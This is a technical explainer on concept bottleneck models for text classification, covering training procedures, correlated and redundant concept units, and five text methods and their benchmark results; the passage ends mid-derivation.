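# Concept bottleneck models for text classification: how named concepts become correlated and are used as a group

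## What a concept bottleneck model is and what it promises

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first scores an input on a list of concepts that people can name, then computes the class from those scores alone. A CBM that classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative might first score each review for "overpriced" and "tasty food". An ordinary neural network computes the class from hundreds of unnamed internal numbers, so a person who doubts the result has very little to check.

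*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and used the models to grade knee X-rays for arthritis and identify birds in photographs. Researchers had built such models for faces and animals by 2009, but end-to-end networks soon beat them on accuracy. Koh and colleagues revived the idea by showing that the accuracy gap could be small. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 papers on CBMs and found that over 80% dealt with images only, while work on text is recent and makes up a small part of the field.

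### The two parts

A concept predictor *g* turns a text *x* into *k* numbers, called activations, one per concept. A final layer *f* turns the activations into a class, so the whole model is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Each coordinate of *g*(*x*) is a named concept unit, and together the units make up the concept layer. *g* is usually a pretrained language model with a small extra layer on top.

In principle, *f* can be any function. Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network for the X-rays and a single linear layer for the birds. Linear layers are now by far the most common choice, and they make predictions easy to explain because they only multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) define a unit's contribution to a class as its activation multiplied by its weight for that class. A CBM's explanation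 of a prediction is normally a list of the largest contributions.

Suppose a model with four concepts has to classify this review: "The ribs were wonderful and I took half of them home. Forty dollars a plate is steep, but we stayed until closing." The reviewer gave four stars, so the correct class is positive. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Concept unit | Activation | Weight for "positive" | Contribution |
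|---|---|---|---|
| overpriced | 0.9 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| slow service | 0.6 | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| tasty food | 0.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| generous portions | 0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

The contributions sum to −0.6. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s) for a sum *s*, converts this into a probability of 0.35 that the review is positive, so the model incorrectly classifies it as negative.

The table makes the error easy to find. The reviewer never complained about the service, but the model seems to have mistaken a long evening for a long wait. Setting "slow service" to 0 by hand raises the sum to +0.3 and the probability to 0.57, which flips the class to positive without any retraining. This kind of change is called an intervention. Koh and colleagues are careful to note that an intervention changes a number inside the model. Here, it shows what the model would predict with a different activation, but not whether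 faster service would have pleased the diner.

Knab and colleagues point out that a concept activation of zero can mean weak evidence, a definite "no" or "unknown", and most CBMs don't distinguish between them. A review that never mentions the waiters and a review that praises their speed would both get 0 for "slow service". Sun and colleagues set negative activations to zero because it was unclear whether a negative value meant the absence of a concept or its opposite.

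### What the design offers

Knab and colleagues list three benefits. The review has already illustrated two of them, which are that a person can read the reasons for a prediction and can correct one by hand. The third is debugging. In the review, the error was in *g*, which gave the wrong activation. If the activation had been right but the weight for slow service had been positive, the error would have been in *f* and would have needed a different repair.

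The older alternative is to train an ordinary network and look for concepts in it afterwards, for instance with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a concept from the network's internal activations. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) points out that a probe may detect a concept that the network doesn't use. On the birds, Koh and colleagues found that linear probes got about 9% of concept values wrong, against about 3% for the bottleneck models. Changing a probe's output also has no effect on the network's prediction, whereas a CBM predicts the class from the concept values alone, so changing them can change the prediction.

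That holds only if the text has no other path to the class. If the designer adds a direct connection from the text to the class to make up for concepts missing from the list, information about slow service can also travel through that connection, and correcting the "slow service" unit no longer removes it.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Training, not the layout of the network, makes the second unit stand for slow service. It pushes each unit towards a target, the concept score, which records how strongly a person or a program judged the concept to be present in a text. Koh and colleagues compared three training procedures.

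In independent training, *g* learns to predict the concept scores from the inputs while *f* learns to predict the class from the true scores, and the two parts meet only when the model goes into use. From then on *f* receives *g*'s guesses, mistakes included, which it never encountered in training. Sequential training fits *g* in the same way and then fits *f* to *g*'s actual outputs. If *g* regularly mistakes long evenings for slow service, *f* can learn to give that unit less weight. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising, over all training examples, the sum of

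$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),\,c_j\big)$$

Here *y* is the true class and *c_j* is the true score for concept *j*. *L_Y* measures the error on the class, *L_Cj* measures the error on that concept, and λ sets the weight of concept errors relative to class errors. As λ goes to 0, the concept term vanishes, leaving an ordinary network whose units are named after concepts but not trained to predict them. As λ goes to infinity, the procedure approaches sequential training. At intermediate values, training can make *g* less accurate on a concept where that improves the class prediction.

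On the bird task, with 112 attributes as concepts and 200 species as classes, the jointly trained model named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, against 24.3% for sequential and 24.0% for independent training. A standard network without concept training had an error rate of 17.5%. On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The best λ differs considerably between tasks. Koh and colleagues chose 0.01 for the birds, but on the X-rays that value left the units so poorly aligned with their concepts that correcting the concept values by hand slightly raised the error.

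Knab and colleagues found no dominant training procedure in the literature. Joint and sequential training are both common. Independent training gives *f* the cleanest training inputs, but fitting both parts requires concept labels, which are often unavailable.

### Correlated units and the number of directions

Running the review model over a thousand reviews gives each unit a column of a thousand activations. The correlation between two units measures how close their activations are to a straight-line relation. It is 1 when one always rises in step with the other, −1 when one always falls in step as the other rises, and 0 when there is no straight-line relation. The layer's redundancy is the average absolute correlation over all pairs of units. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) reports this measure for several text models.

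Some concepts are correlated because they occur together in the world. For example, a kitchen in trouble may well be slow and serve bad food on the same night. Correlation can also come from the list of concepts, when two names mean nearly the same thing. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a paper on image models, gives "has wings" and "flight capable" as an example of highly correlated concepts, and "has red breast" and "has red chest" as a nearly redundant pair.

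Now suppose that the four units in the review model mostly follow the reviewer's mood. In a happy review, the two pleasant concepts go up and the two unpleasant ones go down, so every pair has a correlation of 0.9 or −0.9. The layer has four named concepts, and its rank (the number of independent directions) is also four, because no unit is an exact mixture of the others. Neither count is much use for judging how many different things the layer measures, because the units mostly vary together.

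Neuroscientists face the same problem when they record many neurons at once, and a measure they use for it, the participation ratio, works just as well here. First find the directions along which the activations vary without correlation between them (the principal components), and call the variance along each one *v_i*. The effective number of directions is then

$$D=\frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

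If *n* of the variances are equal and the rest are zero, *D* and the rank both equal *n*. If one of those *n* variances shrinks a little, *D* falls slightly below *n* while the rank stays the same, which is why *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the measure as "softer" than the rank.

For four uncorrelated units of equal variance, each *v_i* is 1 and *D* is 4. If every correlation has absolute value 0.5, with the same signs as in the mood example, *D* is about 2.3. At 0.9, the *v_i* are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and *D* is 16/13.72, or about 1.17, so the four named units vary along little more than one independent dimension.

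If *N* units have equal variance and every pair has the same correlation *r*, their effective number is *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*²), a special case of a formula in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*. Because *r*² is multiplied by *N* − 1, even modest correlations greatly reduce the effective number in a large layer. For example, 200 units that all correlate at 0.3 have an effective number of about 10.6.

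Real layers reach such values. Ranjbar and colleagues retrained the model of Sun and colleagues on AG News, a set of news articles in four topics, and measured a redundancy of 0.275. Sun and colleagues had used 216 concepts for that dataset. If the retrained model kept all 216 and every unit is put on the same scale, its effective number of directions is at most about 12.5, and lower if the correlations are uneven. Sorting articles into four topics doesn't take many directions, so this need not hurt accuracy, but someone who reads the 216 names as 216 separate findings is badly misled. This state is called collapse, meaning that many named units vary together and the layer has far fewer independent directions than names. Not every model collapses. Ranjbar and colleagues' own model for detecting toxic comments had a redundancy of only 0.054.

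### What a name leads a reader to assume

Someone who sees "slow service: 0.6" will tend to assume that the unit detects slow service, that it encodes nothing else, and that the model's prediction depends on it. The architecture guarantees none of these, and any one of them can be false while the other two are true.

Detection depends on the concept scores and on how well *g* learned them. Knab and colleagues distinguish a concept's semantics (which concept it is and what it means) from its grounding (the link between that concept and patterns in the data). A concept's name specifies only its semantics. The usual check on grounding is concept accuracy, the share of concept values that the model gets right on examples held back from training. Koh and colleagues warn that a unit that learned an accidental pattern will pass this check if the held-back examples contain the same pattern. For example,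 if the slow restaurants in the data were exactly the expensive ones, a detector of high prices would score perfectly under the name "slow service".

A unit can detect its concept well and still carry other information, because its activation is a real number. A person would read both 0.60 and 0.63 as "somewhat slow", but the final layer can use the difference. This is a risk whenever the list of concepts is incomplete. A CBM rests on what Knab and colleagues call a Markov assumption, that the text holds no further information about the class once the concept values are known. The review model has no unit for noise, so a review that complains only about loud music breaks the assumption. Either the model misses the complaint, or *g* has learned to raise "slow service" slightly when a review mentions loud music. Such extra information is called leakage. It might explain part of the bird result,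 where joint training reduced the species error by about four percentage points while the average concept error fell only from 3.4% to 3.1%. Slightly better detection of the attributes could also be part of the explanation, and concept accuracy alone can't separate the two.

The bottleneck ensures that the class is a function of the concept layer as a whole, but not that it depends on any single unit. A unit with a weight of zero has no effect, and this is easy to spot. The problem is harder to spot when many units represent nearly the same concept. If we replace "overpriced" in the review model with twenty near-synonyms ("poor value", "expensive for what it is" and so on), each with an activation of 0.9 and a weight of −0.1, together they still contribute −1.8 and the probability is still 0.35. Setting one of them to zero raises the probability to 0.38, while setting all twenty to zero raises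 it to 0.77. The prediction depends heavily on the price units as a group but very little on any one of them. A list of the top contributions would hide this collective use, since each unit contributes only −0.09.

Ablation directly tests whether a prediction depends on chosen units, by setting them to zero and measuring how far the prediction moves. Ranjbar and colleagues did this on GoEmotions, a dataset of texts with 28 emotion labels, using models whose units are named only after training. In their main model, removing the ten units that most supported a label lowered its probability by 0.28 on average, while removing ten at random lowered it by 0.001. The prediction therefore depends on those units, at least as a group. But this dependence is little evidence that the units have clear meanings. The largest gap between targeted and random removal, 0.48, came from a comparison model with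 a single concept layer, trained on the emotion labels alone, without any of the extra terms that were supposed to keep its units selective and distinct. Ranjbar and colleagues attribute the gap to all the evidence in that model having to pass through one layer, and they don't take it as a sign that its units stand for clean concepts.

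## How concept layers are built for text

Every concept unit needs a training target, and these targets are hard to get for text. Few public text datasets include concept labels, and an annotator may have to read a whole review to label it for one concept, such as "slow service", whereas a bird's red breast is visible at a glance in a photograph.

Between 2023 and 2026, five research groups found different ways around this shortage. Four of their methods start from a pretrained language model, called the backbone, which turns a text into a long list of numbers (an embedding). These methods then train a concept layer on top of the backbone. The backbones are mostly small models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are far cheaper to run than a chatbot. The fifth method has no backbone and uses GPT-4 to read the texts.

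### Human labels extended by ChatGPT

The method closest to the original design is C3M, which Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*. It starts with texts that people have labelled for each concept. One source was CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews labelled for aspects such as food and service. Each label is positive, negative or unknown, so the review of the forty-dollar ribs would get "positive" for food and "unknown" for service. The team also labelled film reviews from IMDB for acting, storyline, emotional arousal and cinematography, deliberately limiting this set to 100 reviews.

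The team then gave ChatGPT the human concepts and asked what else matters when judging a film, which added concepts such as soundtrack. They dropped concepts whose frequency in the reviews fell below a fixed threshold.

ChatGPT also did most of the labelling. Each prompt contained three human-labelled examples, one for each possible answer, followed by a new review and the name of a concept. ChatGPT labelled the added concepts in the human-labelled reviews and all the concepts in a larger unlabelled collection. This takes one query per concept for each text, so the number of queries grows quickly as texts and concepts are added.

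Tan and colleagues compared the three training procedures and chose joint training, which gave the best scores on both the concepts and the task. They attribute this to joint training being the only procedure in which the backbone can keep adapting to the class.

ChatGPT's labels contain errors, and C3M uses a technique called MixUp to limit the damage. It blends pairs of training examples. For two texts *i* and *j* with embeddings *z*, concept labels *c* and classes *y*, the blend is

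$$\hat z=\hat\lambda z_i+(1-\hat\lambda)z_j,\qquad \hat c=\hat\lambda c_i+(1-\hat\lambda)c_j,\qquad \hat y=\hat\lambda y_i+(1-\hat\lambda)y_j$$

The mixing share, λ̂, is drawn at random and is always at least one half, so each blend stays closer to text *i*. If λ̂ is 0.8 and only text *i* has a positive label for food (coded as 1, with 0 for negative), the blended label is 0.8. The training loss adds the errors on blends that start from a human-labelled text to the errors on blends that start from a ChatGPT-labelled text, with an adjustable weight on the second group. Because labels are blended, a single wrong label usually has less effect on the model.

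On CEBaB, where the task is to predict a review's star rating, a RoBERTa model with a concept layer reached 71.0% accuracy when trained on human labels alone. Adding the ChatGPT-labelled reviews without MixUp lowered accuracy to 69.9%, while adding them with MixUp raised it to 72.9%. An ordinary RoBERTa trained on the same enlarged collection reached 73.1%, so the concept layer lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

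Accuracy on the film reviews rose more, from 82.3% to 99.7%. Most of that rise probably had little to do with concepts, because the ordinary RoBERTa, with many more than 100 reviews to learn from, improved from 84.1% to 99.1% on the same data. Concept labels made a clearer difference for an LSTM, an older and much weaker model. Its accuracy on the human-labelled CEBaB reviews was 40.6% without concepts and 56.5% with them.

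All these figures date from 2023. A later summary, *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks (Extended Abstract)* by Tan, Cheng and colleagues, prints some of the task scores in the concept score columns, so the original figures are the ones to use.

ChatGPT has no part in the finished model, so a prediction needs no further queries.

### Concepts that GPT-4 proposes and measures

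Text Bottleneck Models use no human labels. GPT-4 generates the concepts and scores every text on them, as Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*.

Each concept here has a name, a description, a question, a set of possible answers, a guide for choosing between them and a number for each answer. For a concept called "build quality" in product reviews, the question is what the review says about how well the product is made. "Positive" maps to +1 and "negative" to −1. "Uncertain" and "not applicable" both map to 0, so a 0 can mean either one.

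The list of concepts starts empty and grows as follows:

1. The program looks for training texts that the current concepts can't tell apart but that the model predicts badly. Suppose the list contains only "atmosphere" and "food quality". A three-star review that praises both but complains about a short menu gets the same scores as a five-star review that praises everything.
2. GPT-4 receives these hard cases, together with the existing list, and proposes a concept that would separate them, such as "menu variety".
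3. A second prompt repairs common faults, such as an ambiguous question.
4. GPT-4 scores the texts on the new concept, and the program refits the final layer. The concept stays only if it improves the predictions by a set margin on a random sample of 100 training texts.

After 30 rounds the list has at most 30 concepts. Training fits only the final layer, which is an ordinary linear or logistic regression. For each new text, GPT-4 has to answer the question for every concept and quote a supporting passage, so the number of queries per prediction grows with the list.

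Because of that cost, Ludan and colleagues used only 250 texts for training and 250 for testing on most of their 12 datasets. On three sentiment classification tasks, their concept model averaged 89.6% accuracy, against 90.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and 82.5% for a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. The comparison with DeBERTa is weak evidence about concept layers, because DeBERTa had to learn each task from 250 examples while GPT-4 could already interpret reviews. GPT-4 itself is a fairer comparison. When it predicted the class directly after seeing up to ten examples, it averaged 84.0% on the three tasks. Almost all of its deficit came from one dataset of poems, and on the other two datasets it was level with the concept model or slightly ahead.

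The method did worse on tasks other than sentiment. It reached 86.0% on AG News, against 90.8% for GPT-4 answering directly, a difference of 12 articles out of 250. It reached 75.5% on fake news, against 95.0% for the fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Ludan and colleagues suggest that sentiment splits easily into separate judgements that a linear layer can add up. In fake news the judgements depend on each other, because whether a claim is true can depend on when someone made it. These results date from 2023, and today's language models may well measure the harder concepts better.

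Showing the old concepts when asking for new ones did not prevent duplicates. Three members of the team rated the concepts for six datasets and found about 25% redundant. They also judged that 15% "leaked", meaning that the concept's question was more or less the classification task itself. This differs from the kind of leakage in which an activation carries hidden extra information. On the Yelp reviews, for example, "customer recommendation" caused a large drop in the error. Whether a customer recommends a restaurant is very close to how many stars they gave it, so this concept may explain less than its weight suggests.

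### Scores from sentence embeddings

Labelling with a language model becomes impractical for large datasets. DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, has 560,000 training texts. Sun and colleagues wanted to label these texts for 476 concepts, which would have taken about 267 million queries. Their method, CB-LLM, uses ChatGPT only to write the list of concepts and builds the rest of the model in four further steps.

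ChatGPT gets one prompt per class and returns concepts typical of that class. The full list is the union of these concepts, and the program records which class each one came from. There are 208 concepts for SST2 (short passages from film reviews), 248 for Yelp, 216 for AG News and 476 for DBpedia. That averages 104 concepts per class for SST2 and 34 for DBpedia.

**Scores.** A sentence-embedding model, trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, turns both the text *x* and the name of each concept *c_j* into vectors. The concept score is their dot product:

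$$S_j(x)=\mathcal{E}(c_j)\cdot\mathcal{E}(x)$$

This took about 1.7 hours for all of DBpedia, while labelling only 1,000 of its texts with a language model took 8.8 hours. The drawback of the faster method is that its score measures how similar two pieces of text are, which is not quite the same as whether the concept is present.

**Correction.** Automatic Concept Correction (ACC) then changes the scores using the true class *y*. If *M*(*c_j*) is the class for which ChatGPT wrote concept *c_j*, the corrected score is

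$$S^{\mathrm{ACC}}_j(x)=\begin{cases}S_j(x) & \text{if } S_j(x)>0 \text{ and } M(c_j)=y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the ribs review has raw scores of 0.40 for "tasty food", 0.30 for "overpriced", 0.20 for "generous portions" and 0.15 for "slow service". Because the review's true class is positive, ACC keeps the scores for food and portions and sets the other two to zero. This removes the mistaken score for "slow service", but it also removes the correct score for "overpriced", since the reviewer did call the price steep.

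**Concept layer.** Training adjusts the backbone and the concept layer together so that each text's activations match its corrected scores. The measure of the match is called cos cubed:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(a,s)=\frac{\bar a^{\,3}\cdot\bar s^{\,3}}{\lVert\bar a^{\,3}\rVert\,\lVert\bar s^{\,3}\rVert}$$

*a* is the vector of activations and *s* is the vector of scores. The bar means the average has been subtracted, and the cube applies to each entry. After cubing, a score twice as far from the average as another is eight times as large, so training concentrates on the concepts that stand out. Since the formula is a cosine, it compares the pattern across the concepts and ignores the overall size of the activations.

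**Final layer.** A function called ReLU sets negative activations to zero, and a linear layer learns to predict the class from what remains. This is sequential training. The final layer minimises its classification error plus λ times a penalty on its weights *W*, known as the elastic net:

$$R(W)=\alpha\lVert W\rVert_1+(1-\alpha)\tfrac12\lVert W\rVert_2^2$$

The first term adds up the absolute weights and tends to push small ones to exactly zero, while the second penalises large weights more heavily. Sun and colleagues set λ to 0.0007 and α to 0.99, so the first term dominates.

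ACC can't run at prediction time because it needs the true class, so only the backbone, the concept layer and the final layer run. The concept layer must therefore estimate the corrected scores from the text alone, and to do this well it has to learn to recognise the class. The correction also pushes the scores of concepts in the same class to rise and fall together.

The following accuracies are for models with a RoBERTa backbone.

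| Dataset | Concepts | CB-LLM without ACC | CB-LLM with ACC | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Language-model labels for 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 208 | 0.901 | 0.941 | 0.946 | 0.927 |
| Yelp | 248 | 0.931 | 0.981 | 0.978 | 0.953 |
| AG News | 216 | 0.901 | 0.945 | 0.951 | 0.897 |
| DBpedia | 476 | 0.983 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.984 |

ACC closes most or all of the gap to the ordinary model. On AG News it cuts the error rate from 9.9% to 5.5%. Sun and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that ACC corrects inaccurate scores. That may explain some of it, but adding the true class to the training targets should improve class prediction even if the scores describe the texts no better than before.

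The last column is a baseline that Sun and colleagues label with the names of both Text Bottleneck Models and C3M, though it is neither of the original methods. They had Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, label 1,000 texts per dataset. They describe CB-LLM as far more accurate than this baseline even without ACC, but with RoBERTa that is true only on AG News. On the other three datasets, the baseline's labels for 1,000 texts gave better accuracy than CB-LLM's embedding scores for the full training set. With GPT-2 as the backbone, CB-LLM without ACC was more accurate than the baseline on all four datasets.

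In the GPT-2 models without ACC, the sparsity penalty lowered accuracy on every dataset, with the largest drop, 0.8 percentage points, on DBpedia. With ACC, the penalty did not change accuracy on three datasets and lowered it by 0.02 points on the fourth. One possible reason is that ACC encodes the class in so many units that the final layer does not need all of them.

### Concepts discovered in the texts

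Long concept lists are hard to read, and many of their entries may add nothing. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) looked for the shortest list that is still enough for the task. Their method, CT-CBM, starts from a classifier already trained on the task and adds concepts until more would bring little benefit.

To create the concepts, Gemma-2-9B, a small language model, first lists the topics of each text. A clustering program then groups topics with similar meanings, so that "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" both fall under "supernatural entities". Gemma names each cluster based on the 15 topics nearest its centre, and each named cluster becomes a concept. A text scores 1 on a concept if any of its topics are in that cluster and 0 otherwise. This takes one labelling query per text, however many concepts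 there are.

Each candidate concept's rating is then the product of two numbers. Both depend on the concept's direction in the classifier's embedding space, which is the average embedding of the texts with the concept minus the average embedding of the texts without it.

- **Importance** measures how much the classifier already relies on that direction. A method called integrated gradients estimates how much each coordinate of the embedding contributes to the correct class. The importance is the size of this contribution along the concept's direction, averaged over the training texts.
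- **Identifiability** measures how well the direction detects the concept. The program flags every text whose position along the direction is above the median, and compares the flags with the concept scores. The result is an F1 score, which is high only if most flagged texts contain the concept and most texts with the concept are flagged.

Using the median as the threshold makes the rating favour common concepts, because it always flags half of the texts. If a share *p* of the texts contains the concept, and *p* is at most one half, the highest possible F1 is 4*p*/(1 + 2*p*). Even a perfect direction for a concept in 10% of the texts therefore scores only 0.33.

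Picking the highest-rated concepts could still select several that occur in the same texts. CT-CBM therefore groups the candidates a second time, by co-occurrence instead of meaning, and takes the best concept from each group in turn. It starts with enough concepts for at least 99% of the training texts to contain one, and each later round adds another concept per group. Without this grouping, the final list had 19 concepts instead of 12 for AG News and 26 instead of 18 for DBpedia, with almost no change in accuracy.

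To decide when to stop, Bhan and colleagues train two versions of the model in each round, one that predicts the class from the concepts alone and one that also has a residual path, a direct connection from the embedding to the class. They stop when the concept-only version reaches at least 95% of the other's performance, then remove the residual path. If the version with the residual path is 92% accurate, the concept-only version needs only 87.4% accuracy, so "complete" is a fairly loose term here. At prediction time, the finished model runs the backbone, the concept layer and a sparse linear final layer.

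The results were usually well inside that margin. With BERT on AG News, CT-CBM reached 90.6% with 12 concepts, against 91.0% for the original classifier. On DBpedia both were above 99%. The exception was a set of medical abstracts, where accuracy was 56.7% with 15 concepts, against 62.7% for the original classifier. The stopping rule can miss such a loss because it compares the two new versions only with each other.

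For these results, Bhan and colleagues used concepts labelled using C3M's method, with Gemma instead of ChatGPT. With CT-CBM's own clustered concepts, again 12 of them, BERT reached 91.1% on AG News. They also ran C3M and CB-LLM on the same data, each with 41 concepts, and got 90.1% and 90.0%. They left out Text Bottleneck Models, which they don't consider concept bottleneck models in the strict sense because GPT-4 detects the concepts at prediction time.

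### Units that get their names after training

The four methods so far assign each unit a meaning before training it. Gated Concept Adapters (GCA), by Ranjbar and colleagues, trains the units first and assigns their meanings afterward. The units learn without concept scores, using only the class labels and penalties that push them to be selective and distinct.

The units are also in a different place. A language model processes a text in a series of layers, and the other methods read only its final output. GCA attaches a small module to each of several layers. In the classification models, the module works on one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With *h* as the token's embedding at that layer, and leaving out constant terms, it computes

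$$r=W_{\uparrow}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\downarrow}h),\qquad g=\sigma(W_g r/\tau),\qquad c=g\odot r$$

The matrix *W*↓ compresses the embedding into fewer numbers, which keeps the module from copying it, and *W*↑ turns those numbers into one raw value per unit. The gate *g* multiplies each raw value by a number between 0 and 1, so a unit can be near zero on one token and active on the next. The constant τ controls how sharply the gates open and close.

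A weighted average over the tokens then gives each unit one activation per layer. To score a class *k*, the model weights the layers by how useful they are for that class and applies a linear layer:

$$o_k=b_k+\sum_{\ell}a_{k\ell}\sum_j w_{kj}\,c_j^{(\ell)}$$

Here *a* is the weight of layer ℓ for the class, and *w* is the final-layer weight of unit *j*. A unit's contribution is therefore a product of three numbers instead of two, which makes the model a little harder to interpret than an ordinary CBM. The layer weights depend on the activations, so changing one unit can also change how much the others contribute. Also, unit 7 at an early layer shares its final-layer weight with unit 7 at a late layer, although the two have separate modules and may respond to different things.

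Naming starts after training. For each unit, a program collects the phrases and example texts that activate it most. Two language models propose names and a third chooses between them. Ranjbar and colleagues treat the names as summaries of this evidence and do not claim that they are correct definitions. On AG News, the evidence included teams and scores for sports predictions, and profits and oil prices for business predictions. The classifier does not use the names, or the language models that proposed them, to make predictions.

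The loss in accuracy depends on the task. On AG News, GCA trained end to end reached 94.4%, against 94.8% for an ordinary RoBERTa. On GoEmotions, which has 28 emotion labels, macro-F1 (F1 averaged over all labels, with rare and common ones weighted equally) fell from 0.523 to 0.459, and scores dropped most for rare emotions. A second version freezes a RoBERTa already trained on the task and trains only the added parts. It recovered most of the loss on GoEmotions, with a macro-F1 of 0.509, and reached 95.1% on AG News.

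For toxic comments, using concepts lowered F1 on the main label only slightly, from 0.716 to 0.708. Ranjbar and colleagues also tried a much broader task, in which the language model Qwen predicted a missing verb from its whole vocabulary. The correct verb was among its top five predictions 75.7% of the time with a concept layer and 81.0% without one, even though the layer had 768 units.

### Where the meaning of a unit comes from

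AG News is the only dataset with results for all five methods, although those for C3M come from the rerun by Bhan and colleagues. The raw accuracies aren't comparable because the backbones and the amounts of training data differ, but each method can be compared with an ordinary model from the same experiment. C3M, CB-LLM, CT-CBM and the end-to-end GCA all scored within one percentage point of the ordinary model. Text Bottleneck Models, trained on 250 articles, scored about five points below the best ordinary model in their experiment.

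GCA learned without concept scores, yet it classified text about as accurately as CB-LLM, which learned from scores for 216 concepts. High task accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the units mean what their names suggest. Whether they do depends much more on where their meaning came from, and the five methods differ mainly in that source.

| Method | Source of a unit's meaning | Who or what scores the training texts | What is trained | What runs at prediction time |
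|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3M | Human labels, extended by ChatGPT | People for some texts, ChatGPT for the rest | Backbone, concept layer and final layer, jointly | The trained model |
| Text Bottleneck Models | A language model's judgement | GPT-4 | Final layer only | GPT-4 for every concept, then the final layer |
| CB-LLM | Embedding similarity to a concept's name, corrected by class | A sentence-embedding model, then ACC | Backbone and concept layer, then the final layer | The trained model |
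| CT-CBM | A cluster of topics discovered in the texts | Gemma-2-9B and a clustering program | Concept layer and final layer, on a classifier that already knows the task | The trained model, without the residual path |
| GCA | A name given after training | Nobody | Concept modules and final layer, with or without the backbone | The trained model |

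## How concept labels make units correlated

If the concept scores for "slow service" and "bad food" rise and fall together across the training texts, two units that match those scores perfectly will also rise and fall together. Some of the correlation between units is therefore already in the targets before training starts. It can come from the texts, the list of concepts, the way a program scores the concepts and, in CB-LLM, the step that corrects the scores using the class label.

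### Concepts that occur together

Some concept labels correlate because the concepts themselves occur together. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) gives the example of patients with lung lesions, who tend to be on support devices. Accurate labels for these two concepts will correlate, and a model whose units showed no relation between them would be wrong.

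The class a text belongs to also makes concepts correlated. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, and that 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones praise the food, with the same percentages for praising the staff. Suppose also that the two kinds of praise are uncorrelated within each class. Across all reviews they still have a correlation of 0.36, because a review that praises the food is probably positive, and positive reviews usually praise the staff. Designers choose concepts that help tell the classes apart, so most useful concepts are correlated to some extent for this reason alone.

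### Long lists of similar concepts

Sun and colleagues built the concept lists for CB-LLM by giving ChatGPT four hand-written concepts per class and asking for "other different" features. They requested 100 per class for the film and Yelp reviews, 50 for AG News and 30 for DBpedia. On three of the four datasets, the final list is exactly as long as the examples and the requested concepts combined. AG News, for instance, has 216 concepts, which is 4 + 50 for each of its four classes. They seem to have kept every concept, however similar it was to another.

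A list of a hundred reasons to dislike a film is likely to contain near-synonyms, because it is hard to find that many distinct reasons. For an encyclopedia entry about an Italian composer, the five concepts with the largest contributions included "the artist's cultural significance" and "the artist's enduring legacy". Any scorer that rates a text highly on one of these will almost always rate it highly on the other.

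Opposite concepts have a similar effect. The hand-written examples for Yelp include "overpriced" for negative reviews and "great value for the price" for positive ones, and the other three pairs (on food, service and products) are also opposites. Accurate scores for two opposite concepts are strongly negatively correlated, which adds to redundancy just as a positive correlation does.

### What embedding scores have in common

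A CB-LLM score is the dot product of a text's vector and a concept's vector. If the text vectors varied equally in every direction, the correlation between two concepts' scores would equal the cosine of the angle between the concept vectors. Near-synonyms have similar vectors, so their scores would be strongly correlated.

Real text vectors vary more in some directions than in others. In film reviews, one of the main directions is likely to be overall sentiment. Each score then has two parts:

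$$S_j(x)=a_j\,t(x)+e_j(x)$$

Here *t*(*x*) is the text's position along the sentiment direction, and *a_j* is how much the concept's name aligns with that direction. *a_j* is positive for "engaging plot" and negative for "flat characters". The remainder, *e_j*(*x*), is specific to the concept.

Suppose that the sentiment part has half the standard deviation of the remainder, and that the remainders are uncorrelated with each other and with sentiment. Every pair of concepts then has a correlation of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 in absolute value. Even correlations this small reduce the effective number of directions to about 22 for the 208 film review concepts.

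CB-LLM's training removes one kind of shared variation. Its similarity measure first subtracts each text's average concept score, so raising all of a text's scores by the same amount doesn't change its target pattern. Variation from sentiment remains because sentiment raises some scores and lowers others.

Embeddings can also reflect a text's subject more than its opinion, so a review that discusses a film's jokes may score high on both "great humor" and "lack of humor or wit". Even in a CB-LLM trained with ACC, the unit "clever and unexpected humor" activates strongly on a complaint about a film that relies on "knees in the crotch" for laughs.

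### How ACC adds the class to every score

In a sports article from AG News, ACC keeps the positive scores of the 54 sports concepts and sets the other 162 concepts to zero. In a business article, it sets all 54 sports concepts to zero. The sports concepts are therefore nonzero only in sports articles, which makes them correlated even if their raw scores were uncorrelated.

An idealised calculation shows how strong this effect can be. It describes the training targets, not measurements of trained units, and does not come from Sun and colleagues. Assume that every raw score has mean *m* and standard deviation *s* after negative scores are set to zero, and that it is independent of the other scores and of the text's class. A share *p* of the texts belongs to the class in question.

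1. The corrected score *T_j* equals the raw score in a share *p* of the texts and is zero in the rest. Its mean is *pm*, and the mean of its square is *p*(*m*² + *s*²).
2. The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}(T_j)=p(m^2+s^2)-p^2m^2=p\big[(1-p)m^2+s^2\big]$$

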